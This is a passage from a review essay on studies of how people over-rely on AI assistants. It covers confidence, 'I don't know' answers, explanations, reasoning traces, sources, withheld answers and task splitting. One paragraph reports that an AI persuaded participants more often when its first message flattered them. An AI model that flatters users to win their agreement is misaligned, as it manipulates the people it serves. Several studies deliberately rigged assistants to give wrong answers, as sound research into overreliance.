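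Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict resistance to the AI. Participants who scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation.

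The AI's manner may matter too. It was more likely to persuade participants when its first message flattered them, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. In Experiment 4, the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors' and used mathematics far more often, which may help explain why the AI persuaded more people. None of the experiments varied fluency on its own.

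Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist the advice. The instructions did warn them that the advisor might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge an assistant's answer could also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer.

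In Studies 1a to 3, participants in the AI groups could request the AI's answer, and in Study 4 it appeared automatically. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
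| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer, and they were right less often than people without it. The AI must therefore have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. It also made people more confident. In the unpaid groups of Study 2, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

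Payment made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and gave more correct answers. They also said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without the AI. Based on these averages, participants with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents.

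Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. Ordinary trust in the AI could produce the same result. Answering pays off under this payment scheme whenever you think the answer is more likely right than wrong, so participants who believed the AI was usually right had good reason to stop saying "I don't know". Their mistake was overestimating an AI that the researchers had set up to fail. The experiments show how much harm that belief can do when it is false, but not how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, or whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an assistant that was usually right.

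### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

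In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, although they opened it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77.0% versus 65.3%), even though about half its answers were wrong.

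Because participants did not answer on their own first, the 79.8% figure includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% better indicates how many people the chatbot misled. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, its wrong answers kept them from a correct solution in roughly 27% of those cases. That is still a large effect, but it is about a third of the 79.8% rate at which people "followed" the wrong answers.

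In the second experiment, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of its correct answers, compared with 87.6%. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take advice.

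The chatbot was right or wrong at random on each puzzle, so feedback on its past answers couldn't help participants judge its next one, unlike the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, which revealed whether the chatbot was reliable in general. Participants in this group also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), which suggests that the payment and feedback made them think harder. This fits the idea that people check when the gain seems worth the effort. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more.

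Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers. But following a wrong answer does not prove that someone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave count everyone who consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer as having surrendered, which includes both people who worked through the explanation and found it convincing and people who copied the answer without reading it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those with higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to, as one would expect if effort plays some part.

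### What people do in real conversations

Ordinary users choose their own questions, and many have something at stake. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two large collections of real chatbot conversations, most of them with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. They found 368,644 exchanges in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. A language model labelled each reply as checking if the user asked for a source or asked whether the assistant was sure, challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting if the user carried on without doing either.

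Users visibly checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of these exchanges, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five of these exchanges, the top tenth had rates of about 71% or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help or information were more likely to be in that group than those about writing.

The assistants gave users few sources to check. Only 1.33% of their responses contained an explicit web link, but 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority. Correcting for errors in the software that detected these appeals to authority reduces their ratio to links from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some links that users saw may also be missing from the data. In the records from Perplexity, an AI search engine, 39.8% of the replies that appeared to cite something had no source attached.

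Users were more likely to check or challenge replies that mentioned an authority, perhaps because those replies dealt with more disputed matters. They were also slightly more likely to ask for support when the assistant expressed uncertainty. These are only correlations, and Biswas and Lin did not test whether the cited authorities supported the claims.

The 28.7% figure is based on users' replies in the chat, so the true rate of verification could be higher or lower. Verification means checking an output against something other than the assistant's own assurance. Suppose an assistant gives the deadline for a grant application. A user who confirms it on the funder's website and carries on chatting counts as accepting. A user who finds that it is wrong and closes the chat isn't counted, because there is no reply to classify. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even if the assistant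 just repeats the wrong date.

Transcripts also don't show whether users judged the answers correctly. Biswas and Lin did not establish which of the assistants' claims were correct, so they counted wrong objections to good answers as challenges, along with corrections of real errors. A low rate of challenges could mean that users are careless or that the answers are mostly right.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people as they used a chatbot to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how many of those errors ended up in participants' work. They also set the time limits so that people would need the chatbot's help.

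Participants who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let more through often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's replies. Some of them had doubts and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, which would have counted as checking in a transcript, but then accepted the false information anyway.

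## Do steps shown together with the answer help people catch errors?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They tested 1,626 people on book reviews, beer reviews and LSAT questions, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out, and people did no better with explanations than with a simple display of the AI's confidence. Researchers had hoped that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes, since a wrong answer should come with a weak argument, and in earlier experiments people who saw explanations were more accurate than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate still, so people could have improved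 just by agreeing with it more often.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers unprompted. To see how this affects reliance, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional assistant, which was wrong half the time. The response included a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

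| Response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages, because many participants who agreed with a wrong answer would have given it anyway. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, and participants did not answer on their own before seeing the AI's answer.

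Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about five. The difference between those two increases was not significant, so there is no clear sign that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, and explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Explanations also reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% of the time to 28% when the answer was wrong.

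Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers revealed the error by contradicting themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones and about 73% of those with no explanation. Contradictory explanations were therefore no more persuasive than no explanation, but participants still followed most of the wrong answers that came with them. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

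Asking for more detail may not help much either. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then answer them again using suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. Participants gave the same answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and these changes were only weakly related to whether they corrected an answer.

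### Trained tutors and lay participants

People who know the subject might be better at using an explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants on a task from the tutors' own work, judging whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. All participants first read guidelines saying that good praise is specific and credits effort instead of ability. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers selected examples so that 80% of the labels were right. Participants saw the label alone, or the label with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. They also judged some examples without any AI.

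| | Right labels followed: tutors | Right labels followed: lay | Wrong labels followed: tutors | Wrong labels followed: lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same judgment by chance or conviction) | 74.9% | 77.7% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label alone | 79.4% | 86.6% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and written reasons | 84.4% | 88.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The first row shows how often people chose the same label as the AI without seeing the AI's choice, so the AI misled far fewer people than the other rows alone suggest. Written reasons increased agreement with both the AI's right and wrong labels. Highlighted phrases had no reliable effect on agreement with either.

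The effect of written reasons on accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. Averaged over both groups, adding reasons to the label raised agreement with right labels by about 3.5 percentage points and with wrong labels by about 6.6. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 6.6). If the AI had been right half the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have fallen by about 1.5 points. In the experiment, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant, and reading the reasons increased the time people spent per example from about six seconds to about 11.

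The tutors followed less of the AI's advice than the lay participants did, whether it was right or wrong. Across the four displays with AI labels, they followed about 82% of right labels and 70% of wrong ones, while lay participants followed 89% and 80%. The tutors were no better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by d′ (0.40 for tutors and 0.41 for lay participants). They were also no more accurate without the AI (69.6% compared with 71.4%), so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who are better at the task. Since the AI outperformed both groups, the lay participants achieved higher overall accuracy by following it more often.

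### Reasoning traces, and arguments for and against

Many current models produce a *reasoning trace*, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Some services show users the whole trace, and others show a summary. A trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, though it looks like one, and it can be long and hard to follow. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the trace from how it is shown to users, and notes that even an accurate trace can make an error hard to find.

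Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested traces on people who mostly could not check the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the open model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats:

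- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, which a second model wrote on instructions to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also from the second model

The data do not support a contrast as sharp as the one in their abstract, which describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that only the arguments for and against genuinely improved people's judgment.

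The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine how many wrong answers people accepted:

- Wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the answer alone, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other formats, along with d′.

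| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.54 |

People who saw full traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and hardly any more wrong ones. They judged as accurately as people who saw arguments for and against, and their d′ was slightly higher. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, which show no increase in acceptance of wrong answers: 54.0% with traces and 54.2% with the answer alone. The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%.

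Traces and one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers. With arguments for and against, people still accepted 57% of all answers, but they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. That is better if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, and in that narrower sense the authors' preference for two-sided arguments is reasonable.

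But the sample is too small to establish even this. In each format, 25 people judged four wrong answers each, which gives about 100 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two formats would be about 14 percentage points. The drop in wrong answers accepted from 53% to 47% is well within that margin, and so is the gap between 58% and 47%. The rise in right answers accepted, from 61% to about 75%, is just outside it, but judgments by the same person are not independent, and the researchers compared five formats. They reported no significance tests. Reliably detecting a six-point difference in wrong answers accepted would take more than 200 people per format.

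The arguments against an answer were also less specific to that answer than the name suggests. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the argument was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation. Anyone could make these mistakes on the problem, and the argument gave no evidence that the AI had. A user who can't do the calculus can't tell such warnings from a real objection.

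Participants' sense that they understood an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. They said the trace helped them understand the AI's answer in 56.5% of cases, and they accepted 87% of those answers but only 36% of the others. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't. Palod and colleagues note that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace may be a weak warning sign. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may have made its trace seem more helpful.

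Making the steps easier to read does not necessarily help people catch errors. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped users recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

### Which errors readers notice

The experiments above measured whether people accepted the answer, not what they noticed in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in step-by-step reasoning about moral situations. Each of 800 online workers saw one image and a description of a situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing step or premise, a contradiction, or an invented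 detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
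| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, and participants could also check invented details against the picture. To catch a missing premise, readers have to notice that the argument needs something the text doesn't state. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which wouldn't be a failure on their part.

Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of reasoning samples from six models that work with images and text, depending on the model. When used as automated checkers, the six models also had trouble with omissions, detecting 30% to 68% of planted ones, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that specifically asked about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound examples.

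Participants who noticed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average and their trust at 1.99. Those who missed it gave average ratings of 4.08 and 3.12, about the same as for sound reasoning. People may discount reasoning once they see a flaw in it, but those who already disagree with a verdict may also look harder for flaws. Participants were also asked explicitly about errors, while people reading an assistant's reply for their own purposes get no such prompt and probably notice fewer.

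Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the share of participants who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%, but left agreement and trust almost unchanged. These percentages are too low to come from the flawed examples alone, so they appear to include the sound ones. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also makes people miss some real errors.

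### Evidence beside the answer

Unlike explanations, sources let people check an answer against something the assistant did not write. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Participants therefore got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more cautious. But when an explanation accompanied the links, they agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, which erased most of the drop.

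Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. The sources were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, yet when the assistant was wrong, participants who opened one reached the right answer only 37% of the time. The figure was 24% when participants had links but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

Putting the evidence on the same screen makes people much more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight factual claims with an AI that was wrong on half of them. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and could open each of the two documents it was based on with one click. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

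All participants saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another group instead saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, for example because two documents conflicted.

| Display | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
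| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant, so the explanations caused no detectable overreliance here, although they led people to read less of the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents at hand protected people from persuasive explanations, and the explanations also referred to particular passages, which made them easier to check. This is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. People may also have used so few wrong verdicts because they could choose to do more research, which is easier than rejecting a verdict and committing to the opposite one.

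In early tests, participants who were asked whether each claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. When a short document answers the question, people may not need the assistant's answer or its reasons.

Reading the evidence gets harder when the answer draws on several long papers. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks statements that may lack support, and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, so users can see the omissions.

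Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tested PaperTrail by editing two AI-written drafts about plans for Mars exploration. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary citations to passages in the papers for the other. Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations. But participants changed the drafts by about the same amount in both conditions. On a scale where 1 means they left the text untouched, reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

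The extra detail had drawbacks. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and new questions took about 90 seconds to process. The guideline was to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, so they may have had doubts but no time to act on them. It's also unclear whether they caught more errors, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people changed. Correcting one false figure would barely affect the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph would lower it a lot. The experiment does show that a display can make people trust a model less without making them edit its work more.

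### When a visible step exposes an error

Seeing the steps helps users catch an error only if the error appears in a step they can check. The explanation about Brazil met both conditions, since anyone can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million. A sign error in a page of calculus also appears in the steps, but a reader who never learned the method can't recognise it. Kim and colleagues caution that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical responses, where readers may not realise that two statements conflict.

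An error can also be in an assumption behind the steps. One question in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. Someone could check every doubling in such a calculation and still accept the wrong answer. One participant accepted ChatGPT's answer at first and found the mistake only after checking the sources.

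A mistake in the steps doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that the correctness of a reasoning trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. A user who finds a mistake in the trace still has to work out whether the answer depends on it, and a user who rejected every answer with a flawed trace would reject some correct ones.

Checking must also be easy enough to be worth the effort, as the maze experiments showed. In the Go problem, the board size is the easiest thing to check. If the assistant put that assumption on its own line, with a link to the rules, a user could verify it in seconds without following the arithmetic.

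## What happens when the assistant gives the steps but leaves out the answer?

Experiments that withhold the answer are the most direct test of whether guidance reduces overreliance, because people can't use the help without working through the steps.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this idea before ChatGPT's release, using questions about food. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one nutritional fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up once before any help, once with help and once afterwards without it. In the first experiment (251 people), a simulated assistant recommended a meal and gave the relevant fact as its reason. In the second (268 people), participants chose a meal before seeing the recommendation and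 reason. In the third (221 people, and 300 more in a repeat), they saw only the reason, without a recommendation.

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while they had it, but only the explanation on its own also helped them answer the later question about the same fact. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people thought harder about the explanation when they had to decide for themselves.

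Each experiment compared one of the three kinds of help with no help, so the comparison between them is indirect. The answer was also easy to work out from the reason, since anyone who knows that avocados are fatty can just look for the meal with avocado in it. The researchers warned participants that the assistant might be wrong, but it was always right, so the experiments couldn't show whether people would catch a wrong explanation.

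### Withheld answers when the advice may be wrong

Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions and jars of beans included wrong advice. They divided the 400 participants into four groups. One group got direct answers with explanations. Another got the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the assistant might not know the full context. A third saw the advice with its most uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got responses that left out the answer, which Bo and colleagues call "implicit answers".

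For the logic questions, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for one of the five options without stating it, so participants had to work out which option the argument supported. For the jar estimates, they deleted the last step of the calculation. For example, the assistant might estimate that a jar holds 12 layers of 50 beans and leave the user to multiply.

The table shows the results for three of the groups, using the measures and, for the jars, the three thresholds described earlier.

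| Task | Advice | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice rejected (RSR) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Direct answer | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| | Direct answer and disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| | Withheld answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Jars, any movement | Direct answer | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| | Direct answer and disclaimer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.17 |
| | Withheld answer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
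| Jars, more than halfway | Direct answer | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| | Direct answer and disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| | Withheld answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.01 |
| Jars, nearly all the way | Direct answer | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 |
| | Direct answer and disclaimer | 0.39 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| | Withheld answer | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.03 |

On the logic questions, withholding the answer raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 44% to 63% (p = .002). The share of good advice they followed fell from 66% to 58%, which could be chance. The appropriate reliance ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.54 when the answer was withheld (p = .09), to 1.35 when uncertain words were highlighted, and to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). Only the disclaimer's improvement was statistically significant.

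The disclaimer did only slightly better than withholding the answer. If good and bad advice were equally common, people would have chosen correctly between their own answer and the assistant's about 55% of the time with direct answers, 60% with withheld answers and 64% with the disclaimer. Both changes may well have helped, but Bo and colleagues compared each only with direct answers, and the logic task had only two questions. The disclaimer is more attractive mainly because it added almost no time and, if anything, participants followed more of the good advice.

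Neither change had a detectable effect on how many logic questions people got right. Across all four groups, participants answered 36.0% correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the better of their own answer and the assistant's.

The jar results are less favourable to guidance. At the middle threshold, people counted as following advice if they moved more than halfway towards the assistant's estimate. With direct answers, they followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad. When the answer was withheld, they followed 45% of each, so their choices no longer distinguished good advice from bad. The fall in the ratio was not statistically significant (p = .1), but there is no sign of better judgment. The paper also lists the drop in good advice followed, from 80% to 45%, as non-significant (p = .17). This seems inconsistent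 with the p-value below .001 for the smaller drop at the lowest threshold, and may be a misprint.

One likely reason is that the assistant left the wrong part of the work to the user. If it overestimates the number of layers in a jar, the mistake is still there in the steps, and multiplying by 50 doesn't reveal it. The user just does arithmetic that the assistant would probably have got right. In terms of the earlier inequality, this makes the advice harder to use without making it easier to check. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest that people discarded the advice because extracting the number wasn't worth the effort.

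People also took longer when the assistant withheld the answer, but they didn't make better decisions. Bo and colleagues divided the time people spent with the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. In the jar task, this ratio was nearly twice as high when the assistant withheld the answer as when it gave the answer directly.

Participants may have realised they were passing up useful help. In the jar task, people's confidence rose significantly more when they made the right choice about the advice than when they made the wrong one, but only when the advice left out the answer. Bo and colleagues think some people knew the advice could help them but didn't want to do the sum. On the logic questions, by contrast, confidence rose more after wrong choices than right ones across all four groups combined.

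It is unclear how long these effects would last. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every reply. The same doubt applies to most research on getting people to think critically about AI advice, because it has mainly tested short interventions in single sessions (de Jong, 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*).

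### Evidence without a verdict

Withholding the answer worked better in a set of experiments on fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker to help them. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show the workers any part of this output and hide the rest.

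Overall, 87.7% of the AI's verdicts were correct, compared with 75.1% of the workers'. But on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right only about 60% of the time, and people working alone did better. The main results cover only these 280 sentences, so they apply to a setup where the AI handles the easy cases alone and people help with the hard ones.

Ten separate groups of about 70 people took part. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. Only the selection with search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help, a statistically significant difference. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct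 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. That difference was not significant, so the evidence did no detectable harm in these cases.

People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were correct about 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only the search results, without the quotations the AI had selected, made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them. So the AI did help by finding the few sentences worth reading.

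### Why evidence may work better than steps

Jain and colleagues hid the AI's verdict and Bo and colleagues hid its answer, but only the first approach clearly left people better off. The most important difference is probably what people could still see. Bo and colleagues still showed an argument for the unnamed option, which leads readers to that option and is misleading if the option is wrong. The website quotations that Jain and colleagues showed don't depend on the AI's verdict in the same way, and can be perfectly good when the verdict is wrong.

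Suppose an AI is checking the sentence "The museum opened in 1911" and finds a page that says "Work on the museum began in 1911, and it opened three years later." The AI might mistakenly call the sentence accurate because the date matches. Someone who reads only the quotation can see that the museum opened in 1914, but someone who first reads that "the source confirms the date of 1911" may not look at the quotation closely enough to notice.

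*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related criticism that designs that withhold a recommendation still explain only the machine's own decision and don't help people assess the other options. A participant who read an argument for one answer to a logic question learned nothing about why another might be better.

Another selection in the fact-checking experiments, which showed people the AI's reasoning about each claim but not its verdict, fits this account. People who saw it did better than people without help when the AI was right, and slightly worse when it was wrong. The second difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people inferred the hidden verdict from the reasoning.

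Participants in the fact-checking experiment could do their own research online, whereas Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to consult outside sources. Bo and colleagues also deliberately made the assistant argue for wrong answers, while the fact-checking AI made its own mistakes. Jain and colleagues point out that the fact-checking AI's evidence may often have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, so their figures for those cases don't show how people would cope with bad evidence, such as an accurate quotation that comes from an unreliable website or leaves out the sentence that matters.

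The experiments also made different comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared people who had help with people who had none, and nobody answered before seeing the help. Bo and colleagues compared withheld answers with direct ones, among people who had already answered. A design can therefore improve on direct answers without improving on no help, or the reverse. On the logic questions, withheld answers reduced overreliance relative to direct answers, but Bo and colleagues had no group that answered twice without advice, so their experiment can't show whether withholding answers was better than giving no advice.

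The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help. This suggests that evidence without a verdict is most useful to people who are still learning where to look.

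### Splitting a question into parts

Another way to share the work is to break a question into smaller ones and have people answer only those on which the AI has low confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer the subtasks it rated below 0.8 and could correct the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

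Here people supply some of the steps and the AI draws the conclusion, which reverses the usual guidance. This setup is still a useful test of whether breaking a problem into steps makes human judgment more effective.

Xu and colleagues used questions on which the model had low confidence in its answer. Several people answered each question, and the majority answer was scored. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly, converted from the paper's percentages.

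| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
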